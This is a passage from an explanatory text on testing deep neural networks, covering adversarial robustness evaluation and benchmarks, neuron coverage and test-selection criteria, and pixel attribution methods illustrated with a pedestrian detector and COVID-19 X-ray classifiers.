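| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Attacks built on the copies simulate those of a black-box attacker, who has to work from a similar model. All six figures are for the same network.

Some papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempted adversarial examples that make the model err. For the 20-step attack, this rate is 1 − 45.8/87.3, or 47.5%, if the attacker tries only images that the network originally classified correctly. If the rate covers all test images, including those the network already got wrong, it is 54.2%. A reader needs to know which images the tester counted before comparing two success rates.

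### Upper and lower bounds

The true robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within that limit. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is, because no attack tries every change and a better one might have succeeded. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) accordingly defines empirical robustness as accuracy under one named attack.

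Certification tries to prove that no perturbation up to a given size ε can change the classification. For the linear detector above, the largest possible change in score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 100ε. With ε = 0.005, the score cannot fall by more than 0.5, so an image with a score of +0.8 must stay positive. The same guarantee holds for this image at any ε below 0.008.

One method for deep networks replaces each pixel value with the range of values that an attacker could give it, then calculates the range of values that each neuron could take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is still high enough, the verifier has proved that no attack within the limit can succeed. But the calculated ranges are often too wide because they include combinations of values that could never occur together, so the proof can fail for an image that is safe. The share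 of images that the verifier certifies is therefore a lower bound on the share that are safe.

Suppose the pedestrian detector classifies 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly, an attack fools it on 4,000 of those, and a verifier certifies 3,000. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 55%. Narrowing this range requires a stronger attack or a tighter proof. Wang and colleagues note that verification generally requires a lot of computation and works only for a limited range of networks and properties, which helps explain why most published scores come from attacks alone.

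A certificate also covers only the images the verifier examined and the distance it used. Heavy fog changes most pixels by far more than 8/255, so a certificate at that limit would not cover foggy images.

### How weak attacks made defences look strong

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so testing a defence with a weak attack inflates its score. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε can resist FGSM but have no robustness to PGD. The problem persists. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a network trained with a noisy version of FGSM scored 0% under a strong attack at the largest ε, while one trained with ten-step PGD scored about 4%.

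A defence can also make PGD fail by disrupting the gradient it follows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one major conference, all claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or too extreme to use. One common design cleans up the image before classifying it, using a step that has no gradient, so PGD has no direction to follow even though adversarial examples still exist.

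Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the clean-up step but leaving it out of the gradient calculation. This works because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so the approximate gradient still points in a useful direction. Against defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. These attacks completely broke six of the seven defences, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which was among the nine, kept an accuracy of 47%.

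They also list signs that an attack is too weak:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.
- The attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on the change.

Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper whose reported score, 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, could not be right. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, any ε above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart.

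### AutoAttack and RobustBench

These failures led researchers to standardise the attack. AutoAttack combines four methods and has no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, and one uses only the model's outputs, so it still works when the gradients are useless. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

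RobustBench, a public leaderboard founded in 2020, applies AutoAttack to published models. Its early table for CIFAR-10 includes several defences that had seemed sound. One from a 2020 conference had 93.79% accuracy on clean images but 0.26% under attack, hardly better than the 0.00% of a normally trained network. Mądry and colleagues' model scored 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had reported. This suggests that PGD measures robustness almost correctly when the gradients are usable, and that the large errors came from defences that hid their gradients.

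Accuracy under AutoAttack is also only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. AutoAttack left the leading model of 2020 with an accuracy of 65.88%, while the developers' own attack left it with 65.87%. The difference is tiny, but it shows that AutoAttack missed at least one successful attack. An adaptive attack, which an expert designs for one specific defence, is a better check. RobustBench's maintainers consider adaptive attacks too slow and too varied to standardise, so they restrict the kinds of model they accept and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

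Automatic warnings may also help. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much further the loss could rise within the limit. A large remaining increase means the attack stopped too early. The tool detected 11 of 12 cases in which a defence was known to hide its gradients, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 64% to 100%.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected RobustBench's results in July 2026. The most robust models on its four lists were:

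| Images and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 18.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.23 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 30.35 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.68 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories instead of ten. All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a robust network after training. No model on the lists is newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a different model first on CIFAR-10, possibly because it used an older copy of the ranking.

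The best score on the main CIFAR-10 list rose from about 66% in 2020 to 75% in 2024, but AutoAttack still causes the top-ranked model to misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

### Do worst-case changes matter in use?

Many engineers doubt that they can learn much from these scores about failures on the road. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that adversarial inputs are unlikely to occur naturally, and the 80 standard deviations in the linear example show how unlikely they are. Miller and colleagues' theory of accuracy on the line relies on the same property of random changes. An attacker is also unlikely to make adversarial changes in a car, because anyone able to adjust every pixel of the camera image by 8/255 could replace the whole image instead.

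The case for the tests is that they expose a weakness that does not show up on ordinary images. People see no difference between the two pictures, so a model that changes its answer must depend on something other than what people recognise as a pedestrian. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such models to a Potemkin village because they work on natural data but fail on other inputs. RobustBench's maintainers say that research on these small changes has also helped with security, interpreting models and resisting other kinds of change.

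The evidence here suggests that robustness may not carry over well to other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 points across ten leaderboard models when it takes the worst result over several distance measures. If robustness transfers this poorly between measures of small changes, a high score at 8/255 is weak evidence of robustness to fog. Bunzel also cautions that results under corruption or distribution shift may differ.

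Which robustness test is most relevant depends on who controls the input. Someone trying to get a picture past a content filter can choose every pixel and try again after each failure, so robust accuracy is directly relevant there. For a pedestrian detector with a protected camera, corruption and metamorphic tests are closer to the conditions it will face. A low adversarial score is still a reason to investigate what the detector relies on, but it does not estimate how often the detector will fail.

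### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of such images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

To see how general this is, Bunzel compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones. The robust models were less accurate than the best normal model for each set of images, by an average of 7.7 to 29.5 points depending on which of the four lists they came from. Part of that difference has nothing to do with robustness, because the best normal models often have better designs. Where Bunzel could find a normal model with exactly the same design, the average loss in accuracy was 4.0 to 14.0 points. This comparison is fairer, though the accuracies come from different papers with different training recipes.

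Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues, whom Bunzel cites, conclude from a theoretical analysis that it would remain even with perfect training. The linear detector gives some intuition for this. Thousands of faint clues can add up to an accurate answer, but an attacker can shift all of them at once, so a robust model has to give up some of that information. Pang and colleagues, whom Bunzel also cites, argue that accuracy and robustness can be reconciled under a better definition of robustness.

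Experiments so far don't settle whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly reduced the error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The loss of accuracy on harder images has also shrunk. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Yet even the best robust models are still less accurate on clean images than the best normal ones on every list.

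Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a normally trained model fails on every attacked image, as the one on RobustBench did, and every error is equally harmful. With Mądry and colleagues' figures, adversarial training reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. The threshold is about 7% if we compare the current CIFAR-10 leader with the best normally trained model, which is 99.5% accurate on unaltered images. The share of altered images might well exceed that for a content filter under constant attack. It almost certainly would not for a car's camera, so the carmaker would need another reason to accept more mistakes on ordinary images.

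## Does activating every neuron show that a network has been tested enough?

After running the robustness tests, a tester still has to decide when to stop. For ordinary programs, code coverage helps: low coverage is a clear warning, though full coverage doesn't prove a program correct. Since 2017, researchers have looked for a similar measure for neural networks, mostly by counting the neurons that the tests activate. With a few exceptions, these counts have predicted poorly how many errors a set of tests finds.

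### DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage as the first such measure. They reasoned that a neuron with an output of zero has no influence on later layers, much like a branch of code that never runs. A neuron counts as covered once its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

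To compare neuron coverage with code coverage, they ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks, which handled handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes, PDF files or Android apps. The ten inputs reached 100% code coverage for every network. With neuron outputs scaled from 0 to 1 and t set at 0.75, neuron coverage stayed below 34% for every network and was 0.3% for the largest. This shows that neuron coverage is harder to maximise than code coverage, but not that it is related to errors.

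Measured coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran the same test images through a 54-layer ResNet and measured 99.95% coverage at a threshold of 0.3 but 20.36% at 0.9.

DeepXplore is also a tool that generates tests. Nobody has labelled the images it generates, so it relies on the workaround of comparing several networks trained for the same task, and searches for images on which they disagree. The search has four steps:

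1. Take an unlabelled image that all the networks classify the same way, say as "pedestrian", and pick one network at random.
2. Pick a neuron that no test has activated so far.
3. Change the image in small steps that lower the chosen network's confidence in "pedestrian", keep the other networks confident, and raise the output of the chosen neuron.
4. When the networks disagree, save the image and move on to the next one, until coverage reaches a target.

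Each change follows the gradient, as in PGD, and tries to increase

Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fⱼ(x) is the chosen network's confidence in "pedestrian" for the image x, and the sum covers the other networks. The chosen neuron's output is fₙ(x), and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each goal. If three networks all start at 0.9 and λ₁ is 1, the first two terms give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a changed image lowers the chosen network's confidence to 0.2 and the other two to 0.8, the result rises to 1.4. The user can restrict how the image changes, for example to darkening the whole image or adding black specks that imitate dirt on the lens.

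Starting from 2,000 inputs per network, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 new inputs on which the networks disagreed. In one case, slightly darkening a picture of a road made a driving network steer right, into the guardrail, instead of left. The tool is less effective when the networks are nearly identical. It found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit-recognition networks whose training sets differed by a single image.

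Neuron coverage seems to have contributed little to these results. Pei and colleagues ran the search on handwritten digits three times with the coverage term and three times without it. Including the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. They argue that the inputs found with the term were more diverse and so less likely to repeat the same fault. They measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its starting image, which rose by 7 to 30%, but images can be far from their starting images and still all show the same fault.

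### An error that full coverage misses

Suppose a tiny pedestrian detector has five neurons, each of which outputs 1 if it finds its feature and 0 if it doesn't. The detector adds 2 points for a torso and 2 for legs. It subtracts 3 for a wheel, 2 for darkness and 1 for a pole, and it reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. A tester tries three images:

| Test image | Active neurons | Total | Answer |
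|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | torso, legs | +4 | pedestrian (correct) |
| Bicycle against a lamp post by day | wheel, pole | −4 | no pedestrian (correct) |
| Pedestrian at night | torso, legs, darkness | +2 | pedestrian (correct) |

The tests activate all five neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%, and the detector answers every test correctly. But a person pushing a bicycle at night activates the torso, legs, wheel and darkness neurons. The total is 2 + 2 − 3 − 2 = −1, so the detector misses the person.

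The detector fails on a combination of features, while neuron coverage checks each feature separately. Even covering pairs of neurons would not be enough. The tester could add a person pushing a bicycle by day (+1) and a parked bicycle at night (−5). Each pair among the four neurons would then have been active together in at least one test, and the detector would have passed every test. Five neurons have only 32 combinations of on and off, so the tester could try them all. But the largest network in Pei and colleagues' study has 94,059 neurons, which form about 4.4 billion pairs.

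Errors can remain even after tests have activated every neuron. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary test set for three PDF malware detectors already activated every neuron, yet DeepXplore still found 789 to 1,253 inputs per detector that made the detectors disagree. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) also reports errors beyond 100% neuron coverage, and cites experiments in which about 25 random inputs achieved nearly full coverage.

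### DeepGauge and surprise adequacy

In 2018 Ma and colleagues proposed DeepGauge, a set of criteria that are harder to satisfy. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) defines four of them. Three require the tester to record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. The examples below assume a neuron whose outputs ranged from 0 to 10.

| Criterion | What the tests have to cover | Example |
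|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | k equal sections of each neuron's training range | With k = 5, an output of 3 covers the section from 2 to 4 |
| Boundary coverage | The regions below and above the range | −1 covers the lower region and 12 the upper one |
| Strong activation coverage | Only the region above the range | 12 covers it |
| Top-k coverage | Each neuron's appearance among the k most active in its layer | With k = 3, the neuron must rank in the top three on some test |

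The score is the share of sections, regions or neurons that the tests cover. One input covers at most one section per neuron, so full k-multisection coverage takes at least k inputs, or 1,000 with the value Chen and colleagues used. Finer sections would not help in the bicycle example, because each neuron there has only two possible outputs and the three tests already produce both.

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, considers the neurons of a layer together. It measures how far their outputs for a new input, called its activation trace, differ from the traces of the training data. A likelihood-based version (LSA) estimates how common such a trace is among training examples of the class the network predicts, and gives rare traces a high score. A distance-based version (DSA) is a ratio:

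DSA = a / b

- a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the predicted class.
- b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class.

Suppose the three test images above were the tiny detector's entire training set. The missed person's trace is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), in the order torso, legs, wheel, darkness, pole, and the detector predicts "no pedestrian". The only training example of that class is the bicycle against the lamp post, whose trace, (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), is at a distance of 2. The pedestrian nearest to that bicycle is also at a distance of 2 from it, so DSA is 1. For the person pushing a bicycle by day, whom the detector recognises, DSA is 0.5. The missed image therefore has the higher surprise adequacy.

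A tester can have people label the most surprising inputs, as at least one carmaker has tried. Surprise coverage instead divides the range of surprise scores into sections and measures the share of sections that contain at least one test input. An upper limit on the score excludes inputs that have nothing to do with the task, such as a photograph of an apple in a test of a traffic sign reader.

### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

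In early studies, researchers found that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage, and they took this as a sign that coverage reflects the power to reveal errors. Chen and colleagues found that adding ordinary images has the same effect. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the k-multisection coverage of a ResNet was 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

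They then compared test sets of equal size. For nine pairs of network and dataset, they built hundreds of test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, each with a random mix of ordinary and adversarial examples. Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria generally had at most a weak positive correlation with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. Likelihood-based surprise coverage had a moderate or stronger correlation in more than half of the nine cases. This is good evidence that comparing whole traces with the training data works better than counting neurons, though the results were unstable and the method's settings are hard to choose.

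*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why coverage-guided tools had seemed to work. Adversarial examples occur almost everywhere in the space that the criteria divide up, while natural images are sparse there. A tool that makes adversarial changes to raise coverage will therefore find errors whether or not higher coverage helps to find them.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They gave two well-known adversarial attacks an extra term that rewards activating more neurons, then examined the resulting tests. In most configurations, tests with higher neuron coverage found fewer errors, used less natural images, and produced outputs more biased towards particular classes. A likely reason is that an attack can change an image only so much,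 and changes that activate extra neurons may not help alter the network's answer. DeepXplore's coverage term had a similar drawback.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with gradient-based attacks. The attacks were better at finding errors and at making networks more robust through retraining. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study, added a larger network and higher-resolution images, and reached the same conclusion.

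The coverage-guided tools' one advantage was that they found errors that adversarial training with gradient-based attacks could not repair. Yan and colleagues attributed this to the tools' wider choice of changes, some of which have no usable gradient. Yang and colleagues removed those changes from the tools, and adversarial training still could not repair the errors. This is a reason to use both kinds of test, but it is weaker evidence for coverage itself, because robustness to one kind of change often fails to carry over to another anyway.

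Even if coverage is a poor guide to the quality of the tests, it might still be informative about the network. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained 100 networks to examine whether those with higher coverage on the same test set are more robust. They measured robustness partly with the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change to alter the network's answer. The score's correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Strong activation coverage was the only criterion with a positive correlation, which was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10. Most of the coverage criteria correlated with one another, so measuring several of them adds little.

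Most of these experiments used small image classifiers. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) studied a network that draws boxes around people in crowded scenes. They altered images, kept those that sharply reduced the detector's performance, and retrained it on them. Performance improved by an average of 26% to 64% relative to the original detector, depending on the type of robustness. In a second version, they kept only the altered images that also raised coverage, but using coverage to choose images brought no benefit.

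### Newer criteria

Supporters of coverage testing can reply that most of this evidence concerns early criteria that treat neurons separately. Researchers have since proposed many others, such as DeepImportance, which concentrates on the neurons that contribute most to the output. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers that had appeared since October 2017. It still lists how structural coverage relates to the goals of testing as an open problem, and calls for standardised evaluation.

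Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores each layer separately and needs no threshold. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs over the tests. For a layer, it is the average absolute value of the neurons' variances and covariances, where the covariances measure how far pairs of neurons rise and fall together. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC outperformed the earlier criteria.

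In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object that adding tests can lower this score. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the four tests together check at least as much as the first two.

To fix this, Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that would lower the score, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tester runs the +10 and −10 pair first, the final score is 100. If the +5 and −5 pair comes first, the tester keeps all four tests and ends at 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it gives no stopping point, and a single layer can account for nearly all of the total.

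The review also criticises how Yuan and colleagues compared the criteria, for instance by assuming that a set of successful adversarial examples should have higher coverage than an ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues reply that a set of only unusual cases may reveal many errors and still leave ordinary behaviour untested. They accept the separate experiments in which NLC guided the generation of new tests, and agree that it can be useful for that purpose.

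Two of the reviewers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped to develop surprise adequacy, a rival method, but anyone can check the arithmetic that rules out NLC as a stopping rule. Plain neuron coverage has all the properties the reviewers ask for: extra tests never lower it, the order of the tests doesn't matter, and its maximum is 100%. Yet it still missed the person with the bicycle. A stopping rule also needs evidence that few errors remain once the tests reach the target, and none of these criteria has that.

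### Choosing which inputs to label

Test selection has a more modest aim. Suppose a carmaker has a million unlabelled road images and can afford to label 200 of them. A selection method ranks the images so that people label the most useful ones first. One simple approach is to pick the images about which the network is least certain. DeepGini scores each image as

1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. With two classes, a 50–50 split scores 0.5 and a 99–1 split scores about 0.02.

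If the tiny detector converts its totals to probabilities with the standard logistic function, the missed person with the bicycle scores 0.39. The ordinary pedestrians score 0.04 by day and 0.21 at night, so a person would label the missed image first. DeepGini fails when a network is confidently wrong, because such an image scores as low as one the network gets right.

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods on images, film reviews and Android apps. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs, an average of 125. The table gives averages over the 22 classification tasks. The last column is the gap between the network's accuracy on the chosen inputs and on the whole test set.

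| Method | Errors among 125 chosen inputs | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise (DSA) | 105.1 | 73.1 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 35.9 |
| Random choice | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 13.8 |

Choosing test inputs by neuron coverage found fewer errors than choosing them at random. DSA was the best or joint best method in 21 of the 22 tasks, but it has to store traces for the whole training set and took about ten times as long as DeepGini. On one set of Android apps, DSA selected only inputs that the network got wrong, even though the network was wrong about only 3.6% of the inputs, a result so perfect that it needs replication.

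Counting errors can also overstate what a method has found. On one film review task, DSA found an average of 123 errors, but they fell into only two clusters of similar mistakes. A hybrid method that chooses some inputs at random found about 35 errors in 7.5 clusters. The number of clusters matters for repairs because retraining on one cluster helps the others much less. When Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on part of one cluster, accuracy rose by an average of 67 to 87 points on the rest of that cluster, depending on the dataset, and by 16 to 32 points on other clusters.

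On the classification tasks, random selection had the smallest average gap between estimated and actual accuracy, beating four methods designed to estimate accuracy. Methods for finding errors make a network look far less accurate than it is, so a team needs a separate random sample to measure the network's accuracy.

Neuron coverage did much better on eight tasks in which a network predicts a steering angle. It was among the best methods in six of them and found 66 errors on average, against 38 for random selection. DeepGini and DSA don't apply there, because the network outputs an angle instead of class probabilities. All eight tasks are based on one driving dataset, so this is promising but narrow evidence for coverage.

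Seventeen of the 30 tasks included one of five distribution shifts: corrupted images, adversarial examples, newer apps, data from another source, or a different mix of labels. The methods ranked in much the same order under all five, which helps testers who don't know which shift to expect. However, the largest network had only 19 million weights, and none of the tasks involved object detection.

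Retraining on the selected inputs helped most when the test data included adversarial examples. For classification, k-multisection coverage gave the largest average gain, 4.37 points, but took about an hour per dataset to select 200 inputs for all the tasks. PACE, which groups similar inputs and picks representatives from each group, gained 4.15 points and took 39 seconds. Retraining on DSA's selections lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, so the inputs that reveal the most errors are not necessarily the best for fixing the network.

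## What can attribution show about a model, and when does it mislead?

Attribution scores each pixel's contribution to one output, and researchers often call the result a saliency map. These maps have helped people find real shortcuts in models. But maps of networks that had learned nothing have also looked convincing, so a plausible map is weak evidence about the model.

### From gradients to integrated gradients

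The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output. For the pedestrian detector, it shows how much the confidence in "pedestrian" would rise if a pixel became slightly brighter. In a linear detector, the gradient for each pixel is its weight, and multiplying it by the pixel's value gives that pixel's share of the score.

In a deep network, the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example with one input:

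F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though lowering x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

- x is the input, and xᵢ is the value of feature i.
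- x′ is the baseline, an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image.
- α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.
- The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the path.

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a real network, the engineer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path.

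Sundararajan and colleagues based the method on two axioms:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the example above.
- **Implementation invariance:** if two networks give the same output for every input, their attributions must be the same.

To illustrate the second axiom, they compare two small networks:

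f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks, f and g, have different internal steps but always produce the same output for the same input. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. Two earlier methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, give different attributions for f and g.

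The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. Engineers can use this property, called completeness, to check the approximation easily. If the sum is off by more than about 5%, they should use more points.

The axioms still leave room for disagreement. SHAP, another popular method, switches features one at a time from their baseline to their actual values and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while SHAP splits it equally between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

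Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0, so its attribution is exactly zero regardless of how the network uses it. A map for a pedestrian in a black coat could therefore leave out the coat even if the detector relies on it.

### Insertion and deletion scores

To compare maps, researchers often check whether the pixels with high scores really affect the output. *RISE* (2018) proposes two measures for this, called deletion and insertion:

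1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. For deletion, replace the top-ranked pixels with a neutral value such as black, run the altered image through the network, and record its confidence in the original class.
3. Repeat with more pixels until none of the original image is left.
4. Plot the confidence against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve. A small area is better, because it means that confidence fell quickly.
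5. For insertion, start from a blank or blurred image and add the original pixels in the same order. Here a large area is better.

Suppose a detector is 90% confident that an image contains a pedestrian, and two attribution methods produce maps A and B. The table shows the detector's confidence as pixels are removed or added.

| Test | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
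| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the measures by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.50 for map A and −0.08 for map B. Map A better shows which pixels this detector relies on.

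The scores also depend on how confident the network is. If another detector had half the confidence at every step, map A's deletion area would improve from 0.21 to 0.11 and its insertion area would worsen from 0.71 to 0.36, even though the pixel ranking would be the same. Comparing these areas between networks is therefore misleading.

A more serious problem is that a photograph with a quarter of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence may drop because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier test of the same kind. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of altering the image from errors by the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead.

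*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods under insertion and deletion also depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels, such as noise or a plausible filling-in of the gap. Changing the replacement can change which method comes first.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tries to separate the explanation from the model by using the attribution method from *RISE* as a control. This method covers parts of the image with 4,000 random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the network's confidence in each masked image, so it needs no access to the network's internals. If a method that uses the internals scores no better than the control, access to them has not made the explanation more faithful. But the control also relies on masked images, so it doesn't remove the problem of unnatural inputs.

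*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that researchers use several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model does. One measure checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output, a test that integrated gradients pass by construction. *NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single measure is neutral between families of methods, so it reports several. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for differences in how much information each method removes during the test.

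*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly. This is reasonable if the curves measure the right thing, but a high score is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is good, because the method was built to achieve it.

Even a perfect score would measure the quality of the explanation, not of the model. If the detector recognises crossings instead of pedestrians, a map that highlights the white stripes should score very well.

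### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

A study of chest X-rays shows how useful attribution can be. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

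They built two datasets. One copied the earlier practice by combining 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a US hospital. The other combined 1,596 images from a COVID-19 collection in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 negative ones from a hospital in the same region. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new images from both.

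*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that the networks' AUC fell from 0.992 on internal images to 0.76 on external ones in one direction, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Since an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, announced that accuracy had halved, but what had roughly halved was this advantage.

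The drop appeared in all ten network designs the team tried, and simpler models did no better. The drop also remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so a difference in how the two datasets defined a positive case does not explain it.

After external testing revealed a problem, the team used an attribution method called Expected Gradients to look for the cause. It averages integrated gradients over many baselines, here training images without COVID-19, to avoid relying on one arbitrary baseline. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted left and right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19.

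As another check, the team trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The networks altered the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

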